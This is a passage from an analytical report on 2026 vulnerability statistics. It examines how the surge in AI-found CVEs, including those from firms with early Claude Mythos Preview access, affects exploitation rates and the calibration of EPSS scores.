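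Garrity also grouped CVEs by publication date and found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of those from the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The earlier figures must also cover half a year, since VulnCheck's count for all of 2025 is much higher. This is the best-designed of the published measures, because the exploited flaws belong to the group in the denominator and nearly all the CVEs in that group had the full 31 days to be attacked. The number of CVEs rose from about 23,700 in the first half of 2025 to about 35,500 in the first half of 2026, so the share exploited within 31 days fell from 0.82% to 0.56%.

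Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in January to August 2026, including only those disclosed and exploited in the same period. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives monthly averages of 10.5 and 18, an increase of about 70%, though the article's summary line puts it at almost 100%. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so n-days rose from two or three a month to about seven. Dividing Google's totals by the number of CVEs gives 0.26% for 2025 and 0.24% for 2026. The share therefore barely fell on this definition, even though the 2026 flaws had, on average, less time to be attacked.

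The 105% rise in CVEs and 37% rise in additions to CISA's catalog that Hinton reported come from an October comparison by Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research unit. The newest count, in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), is 324 flaws added by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 listed for 2025. The 224 must cover the same part of the year, because CISA added 245 in all of 2025, about 20 of them in December.

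| What was counted | Before | 2026 | Change in number | Change in share of CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known exploitation, CVEs of any age (Garrity) | about 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half | +10% | −24% |
| Exploitation within 31 days of publication (Garrity) | 194 for the first half of 2025 | about 200 for the first half | +3% | −31% |
| Disclosed and exploited in the same period (Greig) | 127 in 12 months | 141 in 8 months | +67% a month | −8% |
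| Added to CISA's catalog, October comparison (Hinton) | – | – | +37% | −33% |
| Added to CISA's catalog by 27 November (KBY Technologies) | 224 | 324 | +45% | −38% or more |

Some of these shares combine one firm's count of exploited flaws with another's count of CVEs, so differences of a few points mean little.

The growth in CISA's catalog came late in the year. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026) found additions roughly in line with 2025, and by the middle of the year Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) had them up only 13%. From August to late November, however, CISA added 149 flaws, about twice the 73 it added from August to November 2025, though that base was low (just 11 in November 2025). CVEs at least tripled over the same months, so the share still fell. But VulnCheck's reassuring first-half figures end before this rise, so it would be unwise to assume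 that "steady" still applies.

### Why risk per vulnerability and the number of exploited flaws move apart

On the Talos figures, the share of CVEs exploited changed by a factor of 1.37 ÷ 2.05, or 0.67. For example, if attackers exploited 20 of 1,000 CVEs in one year (2%), they would exploit about 27 of 2,050 the next (1.3%). A randomly chosen CVE would be a third less likely to be exploited, but defenders would have over a third more exploited flaws to deal with.

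Both numbers are right, but they matter for different decisions. The score for a single CVE depends on the rate, while the number of emergency patches a team has to plan for depends on the count. A team that reviews every new CVE by hand has twice as much to read, regardless of what attackers do.

Hinton reports that Talos attributes the gap to attackers needing only enough working flaws to reach their targets, then reusing those flaws against many organizations. Doubling the supply of flaws doesn't double the number of criminals or how many attacks they want to carry out. Google's data don't fit well with an alternative explanation, that AI mostly finds trivial bugs. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, and their share of all disclosures rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.3%. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports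 that flaws found by AI more often let an attacker run code remotely. Still, attackers may never exploit a serious bug in software that hardly anyone runs.

The two numbers also don't measure how many attacks occurred. A catalog has one entry per flaw, no matter how often attackers try to use it. In OpenEMR's case, they made more than 1,000 attempts on eight flaws in three weeks. So the number of break-ins could have risen by much more than 37%, or not at all.

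Forecasting is difficult because quite different changes in risk could produce the same totals. In the example, suppose people would have found 1,000 of the 2,050 CVEs anyway, and the other 1,050 exist only because of AI-assisted discovery. The risk of exploitation might have dropped to 1.3% for both groups. Or it might have stayed at 2% for the first group, with attackers exploiting only 0.7% of the additional flaws. Attackers might even have exploited 2.7% of the first group and none of the additional flaws. In that case, vulnerabilities in the first group became 37% more likely to be exploited, even though the overall rate fell by a third.

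This rules out the simplest argument for raising every score by the same proportion. If the average score had stayed the same while the number of CVEs doubled, the expected number of exploited flaws would also have doubled. A 37% rise in the observed number would then have lowered the observed-to-expected ratio by about a third. Cutting every score by a third would also be a mistake, because it would make the scores less accurate for the flaws that attackers may now want more.

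The dilution may also reverse. Talos expects the surge to level off once models have worked through decades of old code. Discoveries of format string flaws, a class of bug first recognized in 2000, followed a similar pattern, peaking in 2005 and then declining. If the number of new CVEs falls and attackers exploit as many as before, the exploited share will rise even if their abilities haven't changed.

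### Exploitation of flaws found with AI

Garrity tested whether AI-discovered vulnerabilities are especially dangerous by combining a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the two lists, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities, so VulnCheck found no difference in risk. One of the 14 is in a BeyondTrust product, presumably CVE-2026-1731.

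The rates match partly because the 1.4% includes exploitation of old CVEs. Of the 495 exploited CVEs, 148 had been public for more than a year, and AI-credited flaws are presumably mostly recent, so hardly any have been public long enough to be exploited at that age. Leaving out those 148 lowers the general rate to about 1.0%, and comparing only CVEs of exactly the same age would lower it further. On that basis, attackers may have used AI-credited flaws somewhat more often than others, but it is hard to tell from only 14 cases, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.2%.

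Another problem is that the "all vulnerabilities" comparison group may also contain many AI discoveries. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of this year's CVEs with AI, which would mean more than 50,000 such flaws, of which only 1,061 have a public credit. VulnCheck's November update covers only the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited. That is 0.45%, but with only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.6%.

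### Late evidence and shrinking delays

Evidence of exploitation often appears months after the event, so recent periods always appear to have less exploitation than they will later. This affects even the 31-day measure, because investigators have had an extra year to find early attacks on the flaws of 2025. To match the 0.82% of the first half of 2025, the 2026 group would need about 290 flaws exploited within 31 days, 90 more than the 200 known so far. That seems like a lot, but some more will certainly be found.

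Newly published CVEs bias the share further downwards. Of the 93,450 CVEs published by 9 November, about 38% were less than ten weeks old. The remedy is to fix a follow-up time and leave out any CVE that hasn't yet reached it. Zero Day Clock similarly measures each year's CVEs over their first 90 days. It puts the attack rate at 270 per 10,000 for CVEs rated critical on CVSS and 92 per 10,000 for those rated high.

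Figures on the speed of exploitation need even more care, because the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation can fall just because more CVEs are published, even if attackers get no faster. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which Poireault took to mean that attackers are faster than ever. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws from each month's batch of CVEs: four in the first month, two after six months and four after three years. As long as the batches stay the same size, each month brings ten newly exploited flaws with a median delay of six months. If the latest batch is twice as large and attackers exploit the same share of it, this month brings eight exploited flaws from the new batch, two from six months ago and four from three years ago, and the median delay drops to less than a month.

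The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) makes it possible to check whether something like this happened.

| Time from CVE publication to exploitation | 2025, full year | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited by publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
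| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited within 31 days rose only from 38% to 39%, but old flaws now make up less of the total. If we exclude flaws more than two years old, the median for 2025 falls just inside the first 31 days and the median for 2026 just outside, so the whole improvement in attackers' speed disappears. The growing number of recent CVEs explains part of the shift towards younger flaws, and VulnCheck may also have found fewer old cases to add.

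The share exploited by publication day fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%, close to the 23.6% that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports for 2024. This makes 2025 look like the unusual year, so the fall is weak evidence that zero-day attacks are becoming less important. The share also depends on when CVEs are published, since publishing a CVE a week earlier can move the same attack from the first row of the table to the second.

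Nonetheless, only the second row fits the worry about AI. In 2025, attackers exploited 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, or about 40 per half-year. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 75. Unlike exploitation by publication day, this also rose slightly as a share of CVEs, from 0.17% to 0.21%, although a difference of that size could be chance. Earlier publication of CVEs could explain some of the increase, but Google's count of n-days also rose, from two or three a month to about seven.

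## The disclosures of firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Few CVE records include how the flaw was found, so industry-wide counts can't show whether attackers treat flaws found with AI differently. In April 2026, VulnCheck searched for CVEs credited to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and found only one. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, avoids the need to know how each flaw was found by comparing companies instead. Some firms had the model from the spring of 2026 and others did not, so if their disclosures diverged then, access is the likely reason.

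### Who had the model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Several had already used the model for some weeks. IBM joined in May, and Mosk calls these thirteen the Glasswing firms. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also mentions more than 40 further unnamed organizations and up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations.

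The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could get early access. They could use Chinese models, so the study compares Mythos Preview with weaker AI tools rather than with no AI.

The Chinese group works well for counting disclosures but less well for counting attacks. The first evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese product appears a median of 175 days after publication, while for the Glasswing firms it typically appears on publication day. In the study's main window, only eight flaws in Chinese products had evidence of exploitation within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms.

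Mosk therefore adds a second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks, whose exploited flaws become known about as fast as those of the Glasswing firms. Comparisons with this group stop in May 2026 because some of its members may have joined Glasswing in the June expansion.

### Comparing two changes

The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. A rough version can be calculated by hand from the study's monthly averages for each firm. Together, the Glasswing firms published about 343 CVEs a month from January 2024 to March 2026 and about 675 a month in April and May, 1.96 times as many. The large non-Chinese firms went from about 196 a month to 236, or 1.20 times as many. If the Glasswing firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the others, access multiplied their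 disclosures by 1.96 ÷ 1.20, or 1.63.

Mosk's regression does this for each firm and month:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error

Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities in firm i's products published in month t. The constant αᵢ accounts for the firm's usual size, and δₜ accounts for whatever affected all firms that month. After these adjustments, β is the extra growth that came with access. The logarithm makes this growth proportional, so Microsoft can be compared with a small router maker, and adding 1 keeps months with no disclosures in the data.

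Compared with Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026, β is 0.784. This means disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784), or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month on a base of 29. There is no effect when the regression uses a fake launch date one year earlier. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the increase is about 40%. This is less than the 63% from the totals because the regression gives every firm equal weight, while Google and Microsoft account for more than four-fifths of the increase in the total.

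Mythos Preview may not account for all of the growth. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump from February, the increase that came with Mythos Preview shrinks from about 120% to 63%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. For forecasting, it hardly matters whether the flaws were found because of a better model or more spending, since they end up on the CVE list either way.

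Many of the additional flaws were serious. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms, and those that an attacker can use over the network without a login about doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws credited to a firm's own security team rose from about four a month to 32, so the additional flaws were not mainly a backlog of old reports. Epoch AI (2026) found a similar surge in its count of serious flaws at 21 organizations.

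### What attackers did with the additional flaws

Mosk counts a vulnerability as exploited within a month if CISA's or VulnCheck's KEV catalog has evidence of an attack no later than 30 days after publication. Zero-days are included. Every CVE in the comparison had been public for the full 30 days, which avoids the bias against recent flaws that affects simpler counts.

In the table, "before" is the average for the Glasswing firms before the launch. It differs between the two comparisons because they start in different months. Changes are in percentage points relative to the comparison group, and an asterisk marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

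| Outcome for Glasswing firms' CVEs | Before (Chinese comparison) | Change | Before (large non-Chinese comparison) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited within 1 month | 1.42% | −0.92* | 1.64% | −0.61 |
| Exploited within 3 months | 1.73% | −0.78 | 1.89% | −1.24* |
| Exploited by publication day | 1.20% | −0.85* | 1.42% | −0.87* |
| Public exploit code within 1 month | 2.84% | −1.53* | 2.37% | +0.24 |
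| Public exploit code within 3 months | 3.64% | −0.71 | 3.15% | +0.95 |
| Mean EPSS score after 1 month | 0.16% | −0.10 | 0.28% | +0.12 |
| Mean EPSS score after 3 months | 0.30% | +0.14 | 0.41% | +0.12 |

The share of these firms' disclosed vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or roughly two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the share exploited within three months clearly fell, but the one-month change could be due to chance. These estimates are fragile because their statistical significance depends on the comparison group and the time window, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive, not established.

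Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly published Glasswing flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of flaws exploited fell because the firms published many more flaws and attackers apparently did not exploit the additional ones.

Most of the decline is in zero-days, and much of that follows almost automatically from finding more flaws by scanning. Vendors learn of many zero-days by catching an attack in progress, but flaws found by scanning source code have usually not been attacked yet. Adding thousands of these flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers don't change their behavior. The number of zero-days would have to fall to show that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, and so far it hasn't measurably fallen.

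Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. So the people who publish exploit code kept up with the larger supply of flaws, but attackers did not. Relative to Chinese firms, the number with public exploit code grew more slowly than disclosures, at least in the first month.

### The implied change in calibration

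Mosk's results imply a fall in the observed-to-expected ratio, although Mosk does not calculate it. If disclosures rise by two-thirds and the mean score stays the same, the expected number of exploited flaws also rises by two-thirds. If the observed number stays flat, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 1.67, or 0.6, of its former level. A forecast that was right on average before the launch would now predict five exploited flaws for every three that occur.

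This inference applies only to the change in the ratio, not to its level, because EPSS forecasts exploitation attempts that sensors record, while the study counts first reports in the catalogs. If sensors recorded many attempts on the additional flaws and nobody reported those attempts to a catalog, the ratio for the attempts EPSS forecasts fell by less, or not at all.

The mean score is also weak evidence. "Did not change" here means that Mosk found no statistically significant change, and the estimates are imprecise. One month after publication, the mean score was up 43% relative to the large non-Chinese firms and down 63% relative to Chinese firms. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from a fall of almost 90% to a rise of well over 100%. The new version of EPSS does not explain these results, because the mean barely moved when Mosk compared scores for the same vulnerabilities just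 before and after the June 2026 switch.

The counts of exploited flaws are uncertain too. The next table shows Mosk's estimates relative to the large non-Chinese firms as multiples of the earlier number, with 95% intervals based on the study's standard errors. The last column shows these multiples divided by 1.67, assuming that disclosures rose by exactly two-thirds and the mean score did not change.

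| Exploited flaws at Glasswing firms | Estimated multiple | 95% interval | Implied multiple of the observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 month | 1.11 | 0.46 to 2.64 | 0.66 (0.28 to 1.58) |
| Within 2 months | 0.80 | 0.39 to 1.63 | 0.48 (0.24 to 0.98) |
| Within 3 months | 0.66 | 0.32 to 1.38 | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.83) |
| N-days only, within 3 months | 0.80 | 0.22 to 2.91 | 0.48 (0.13 to 1.74) |

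Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. This is true over two and three months. Over one month, which is closest to EPSS's forecast period, the interval reaches 2.64, so a doubling can't be ruled out. The ratio probably fell, and 0.6 is a reasonable central guess, but the one-month data are also compatible with no fall.

The n-day row matters most to a team assessing a newly published flaw that nobody has attacked yet, but it is the least informative. Only five Glasswing CVEs from the launch window had their first known exploitation within the 90 days after disclosure. Before the launch, about 0.46% of the firms' CVEs did. If the launch window means April and May, when the firms published about 1,350 CVEs, the old rate would have produced about six. A difference of one could easily be chance, so the study gives almost no evidence that the n-day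 risk per CVE fell.

### Thirteen firms and two months

There are only thirteen treated firms, and two of them dominate the totals, so the usual standard errors may be too small and the intervals above too narrow. This is less of a worry for disclosures, because the increase relative to Chinese firms holds in several tests designed for few treated groups and does not depend on any single firm. Exploitation is so rare that a few cases at Microsoft could change the result.

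The large non-Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison group because they include Oracle, which says that its database updates from April 2026 onwards include fixes for flaws identified with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's restricted models. Oracle's disclosures rose from about 28 a month to 67 in April and May, which accounts for nearly all of the group's growth. Excluding Oracle, the group's disclosures were flat, the Glasswing firms' disclosures roughly doubled relative to the group's, and the implied ratio is nearer 0.5 than 0.6.

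Other firms in the group had the model, but they matter less because they publish few or no CVEs. Cloudflare had been using it for several weeks by mid-May, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had access in April, according to *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026).

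Outside researchers also complicated the comparison by shifting their attention to other vendors' code. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers without that exposure. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. This raises disclosures in the comparison group and makes the effect of access look smaller than it was. However, Mosk notes that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

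The other limit is that even a large drop in exploitation would be hard to see this early. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms covers only two months of disclosures after the launch and follows each flaw for at most three months. Before the launch, the first evidence of an attack took longer than three months to appear for about a quarter of the exploited Glasswing flaws. Attackers had also largely developed the zero-days of April to September before Mythos Preview was available, and the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month.

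The flaws published so far may differ from those still to be published. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, but Mosk estimates only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Most of the flaws the partners found were still awaiting a fix or the end of a disclosure period, typically 90 days, and attackers may find some of them more useful than those already published.

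### Defenders had the model and attackers did not

The study's biggest limitation for forecasting exploitation is who had access to the model. Glasswing gave it to companies to search their own and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that a small unauthorized group also gained access but had not used it for cyberattacks. When Anthropic released a public version in June, it blocked the model from cybersecurity tasks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Attackers could still use other models, but so could the firms in both comparison groups.

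The study therefore measures how AI discovery changes the pool of published CVEs, but not how AI exploitation changes the risk of any particular one. Suppose a firm used to publish 100 flaws a month, each with a 2% chance of exploitation, and an AI model adds 67 that attackers ignore. The average chance drops to 1.2%, but each of the original 100 still has a 2% chance. If attackers then get a model that turns patches into working exploits, the chance for those 100 might rise to 3%, but the average would be only 1.8%, still below the original 2%. Cutting every score by 40% because of the Glasswing results would be a mistake for the same reason as cutting every score by a third because of the Talos figures.

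It would also mean relying on a period that may already be ending. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark, 2 December, has passed. Mosk's comparison with the large non-Chinese firms covers only flaws published up to May.

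## Checking whether the score's inputs still mean the same

AI can make EPSS scores wrong even if attackers do nothing new. The scores depend on signals such as published exploit code, the vendor, the type of weakness and online mentions. If AI makes a signal much easier to produce, that signal becomes weaker evidence of a coming attack, but EPSS keeps giving it the old weight until its makers train a new version.

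### What exploit code is worth

Exploit code is the most important input to check. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, 2021) called it one of the clearest signs that attackers will use a flaw widely. Jacobs and colleagues found that exploit code contributed more to EPSS version 3 scores than any other class of input, although the most influential single input was the number of references in a CVE's record.

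Exploit code predicts attacks for two reasons. Writing it used to take skill and time, so people mostly did it for flaws that mattered, which are also the ones attackers want. Published code also saves attackers work, and CrowdStrike notes that even simple demonstrations can help others build a working attack. AI weakens both reasons, since a model can write code for a flaw nobody cares about, and attackers with a model depend less on other people's code.

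A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of exploited CVEs that have the signal divided by the share of other CVEs that have it. The signal multiplies the odds of exploitation by this ratio. The December 2022 test of version 3 gives rough values. Metasploit had a module for 14.9% of the CVEs that attackers used that month but for only about 0.4% of the rest, a ratio of about 36. The ratio was about 27 for a listing in CISA's catalog and about 3 for a description that mentions code execution.

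In the following invented example, attackers exploit 250 of 10,000 CVEs both before and after AI makes exploit code common.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited CVEs with exploit code | 50% (125 of 250) | 50% (125 of 250) |
| Other CVEs with exploit code | 5% (488 of 9,750) | 20% (1,950 of 9,750) |
| Likelihood ratio of exploit code | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chance of exploitation with code | 20% | 6% |
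| Chance of exploitation without code | 1.3% | 1.6% |

A model that still used the old chances would predict about 529 exploited CVEs instead of 250, so its observed-to-expected ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.47. Correcting this would mean lowering the scores of CVEs with exploit code and slightly raising the scores of those without. Raising all scores uniformly would make the overall error worse.

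### How far the signal has weakened

AI can already write demonstrations for flaws whether or not attackers are interested in those flaws. In *FORGE*, AI agents built a small web application around the vulnerable version of each software package and then attacked it. They triggered the flaw in 409 of 603 CVEs, at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. The success rate was 68.6% for CVEs with EPSS scores below 0.001 and 62.5% for those at 0.1 or above, though the upper group had only 32 CVEs. If someone published all of these demonstrations, the existence of one would be almost no evidence that attackers were interested in the flaw.

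Most of the failures came from building the test application, not from attacking it. The experiment left out memory-corruption flaws in C and C++ programs, and the applications had none of the defenses of a real deployment, so it doesn't show that attackers could use two-thirds of all CVEs. But a demonstration can count as published exploit code even if it doesn't work against a real company.

Some AI-written code has already reached sources that EPSS uses. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Exploit-DB, an exploit archive, accepted nine of its generated demonstrations and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) accepted 14. EPSS version 3 used both sources.

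Most of the new material is of much lower quality. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 demonstrations and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with roughly 20,000 in all of 2025. They accepted about 45% of the new GitHub repositories, down from about 51% over the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was that a repository contained no exploit code. Many of these held only an AI-generated summary or a placeholder, and others had a script that checks for a flaw without exploiting it. The second most common reason was fake AI-written exploits, which now appear routinely for prominent flaws.

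Peterson warns that many commercial products treat every such repository as a sign of risk without checking it. VulnCheck sells checked exploit data, so it benefits from this warning, but the problem is real for any team that adds its own "exploit available" bonus to EPSS. Fakes do somewhat less damage when they cluster around prominent flaws, because attackers are also more interested in those flaws. They would do more damage if people produced them for every CVE.

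That does not seem to have happened yet. The number of items VulnCheck reviews each month grew by about 40% from 2025 to 2026, while the number of CVEs published each month grew by about 80% through August. In Mosk's comparison with other large non-Chinese firms, exploit code for the Glasswing firms' products kept pace with disclosures. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* puts the share of CVEs with a public demonstration at 2.6% for January 2024 to September 2025. The jump from 5% to 20% in the example is therefore a possibility to watch for, not an estimate of AI's effect so far.

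EPSS also filters GitHub repositories, using a classifier that estimates the probability that a repository really contains an exploit. According to Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT*, only repositories that score at least 0.87 are accepted. In a test on 15 repositories that criminals had used to spread malware disguised as exploits, none scored above 0.64. For EPSS version 5, Empirical Security improved the classifier that detects and categorizes exploit code.

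A better filter removes fake exploit code, but real exploit code still doesn't mean what it used to, because an AI-written demonstration that works passes the filter even if no attacker will ever want the flaw. The new classifier in version 5 may also count different CVEs as having exploit code than version 4 did, so a change in the number of such CVEs in June 2026 could come from the classifier instead of from AI.

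Other signals are even easier to inflate. Version 3 counted posts on Twitter without checking their content or removing automated accounts. Ikar (*Exploiting Trusted Systems*, 2024) planted worthless signals of this kind for one CVE and reported a small rise in its score. Jacobs and colleagues had anticipated such manipulation. They knew of no real cases and expected the variety of sources to limit its effect.

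### Missing fields in the vulnerability database

AI-driven growth in disclosures also affects inputs that people fill in by hand. NIST used to add severity scores, product lists and other details to every CVE in the NVD. NIST (2026) announced that, from 15 April 2026, it would add these details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. It had added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely provides its own severity score when the organization that submitted the CVE has supplied one.

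Missing NVD data could greatly affect EPSS. Version 3 took its vendor, weakness type and CVSS inputs from the NVD, and these made up 1,299 of its 1,477 inputs. Jacobs and colleagues did not fill in missing vendor names, so a Microsoft flaw without product data would have had the same vendor inputs as a flaw from a company too small to have its own input. But Microsoft supplies much of this information itself, and version 5 may use such data directly. Empirical Security mentions improved data feeds in version 5 but does not list them.

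A missing field used to mean mainly that NIST had not yet reached the CVE, but it can now mean that NIST considers the CVE a low priority. NIST always prioritizes flaws in CISA's catalog, so complete product data may partly reflect known attacks. A model can learn this new pattern only from data collected after 15 April. Version 5 came out two months later, and its makers were already testing it on data from 4 May, so nearly all of its training data probably predates the change.

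EPSS calculates its scores automatically, but an automatic model can still depend on fields that people enter. Ed Bellis, Empirical Security's chief executive, told CSO Online that NIST had to narrow its work because the work is "all human-driven", while EPSS is automatic and can cover every CVE. However, EPSS also needs a CVE record. Empirical Security's *Research* page reports that on 5 October 2026 at least 1,983 CVE identifiers were in public use without a record on the CVE list, so tools that read the list could not find them.

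### Can a model trained on past attacks keep up?

Critics say that EPSS reacts to exploitation instead of predicting it. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) studied 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its catalog between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. All 22 scores rose on the second day after listing, and that day accounted for 54% of all score movement in the study.

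The jump is real, but it is weak evidence that the earlier scores were wrong. If version 4, like version 3, used a CISA listing as an input, the score should rise shortly after a listing. Like the earlier studies of CISA's catalog, this one omits similar flaws that nobody attacked. Netzer's employer, Nucleus Security, sells a competing way to combine risk signals. However, the study also found that a public demonstration on its own rarely moved the score much. If this holds more widely, version 4 already gave exploit code on its own less weight than the factor of 10 in the example, and AI-written code would distort the scores less.

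Another criticism comes from Gordeychik, writing for SCADA StrangeLove (2025), who argues that EPSS is good at ranking exploitation that is visible at scale but much worse at ranking targeted, quiet campaigns. His example is MongoBleed, a database flaw with confirmed exploitation and an EPSS score close to zero. More frequent training would not fix this, because attacks that sensors don't detect would still be missing from the training data.

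The makers reply that EPSS is automatic and updates every day, but the daily update refreshes only the inputs, as F5 Labs, a supplier of EPSS data, points out. In the public versions since 2023, the weights have stayed the same for 15 months to two years at a time, although *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes a model that its makers retrain regularly as threats change.

The score history in cvelogic's *CVE-2017-12779* illustrates this. This old flaw's score stayed at 0.46% from the release of version 4 on 17 March 2025 until 15 June 2026, when version 5 was released and the score rose to 2.24%.

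| Change | How it can reach the score | When |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes exploit code for a CVE | Daily inputs | Within days, if the classifier accepts it |
| Exploit code becomes common for flaws nobody attacks | New weights | Next version |
| Attackers turn to a different type of weakness | New weights | Next version, if sensors record the attacks |
| Attackers write exploits privately with AI | New weights, through the attacks that follow | Next version, and only in part |
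| Attacks begin before a CVE is published | No route, because there is no score | Never for those attacks |

The fourth row describes the hardest case for the makers' argument. Anil Madhavapeddy, a developer quoted in tl;dr sec, posted a fix for a web library and within ten minutes saw requests probing his own server for the same bug. He then found that an AI model could write an exploit from a vague description in less than a minute. An attacker who does this doesn't need public exploit code, so the attack can come before any of the daily inputs change.

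The training data for version 5 may also be fairly old. If it used one year of data, as version 3 did, and that year ended around May 2026, the average training example is now about 13 months old, and only the last few weeks of data came after the launch of Mythos Preview. When Jacobs and colleagues tested training periods from six months to three years for version 3 in 2022, the length made little difference, which suggests that attackers' habits were changing slowly then. The same test could give a different result today.

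EPSS adjusts to some changes quickly, as its makers say, but to others only with a new version, as its critics say. Consistent with this, Empirical Security offers paying customers more frequent updates, and its *The Knowing Machine* advertises a separate commercial model with near-real-time attack data. However, a summary on the company's research page reports that exploited flaws are easier to spot than this year's growth in disclosures suggests. If so, EPSS's ranking has held up reasonably well, though its probabilities could still be too high or too low.

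### Counting the same change twice

If the score already includes a change, adding an uplift for it counts the change twice. Suppose, in the earlier example, that someone uses AI to publish an exploit for a CVE. EPSS multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the chance of exploitation from the 2.5% base rate to 20%. An analyst then notices that AI can exploit this flaw and doubles the odds again, which gives 34%. But exploit code now multiplies the odds by only 2.5, so the right figure is 6% if attackers' behavior hasn't changed, and only 11% even if AI has doubled the odds of attack.

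New versions create the same problem. The switch to version 5 raised the score of CVE-2017-12779 from 0.46% to 2.24%. If a team had decided in May 2026 to double all scores because of AI, its figure for this flaw would have been 0.92% before the switch and 4.48% after it, almost ten times the original score. Some of the rise may reflect recent attacks that involved AI, but it may equally come from new sensors, the new classifier or the refined calibration. Not all scores rose, and according to cvelogic, the score of another 2017 flaw fell from 83.38% to 73.40% on the same day.

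Koscinski and colleagues note that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, model or code, so outsiders can't inspect the weights to see what a new version has learned. But they can compare the scores of the same CVEs on the days before and after a release. Inputs barely change overnight, so nearly all of the difference comes from the new version. Mosk made such a comparison for version 5 and the mean score hardly moved, which suggests that the new version did not raise scores generally for the CVEs in that study.

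The more useful test is to measure how much exploitation the scores still miss. A team with suitable attack data can take a group of CVEs that AI should affect, add up their scores at the start of each month, and compare the total with the number that attackers exploited that month. For example, suppose attackers used to exploit 2% of the group each month and the average score was also 2%. Attackers now exploit 3%, and the average score has risen to 2.6%. Exploitation has grown by half, but the scores already reflect most of that increase, so they only need to be multiplied by 3.0 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15. Multiplying them by 1.5 would give 3.9%, which is 30% too high.

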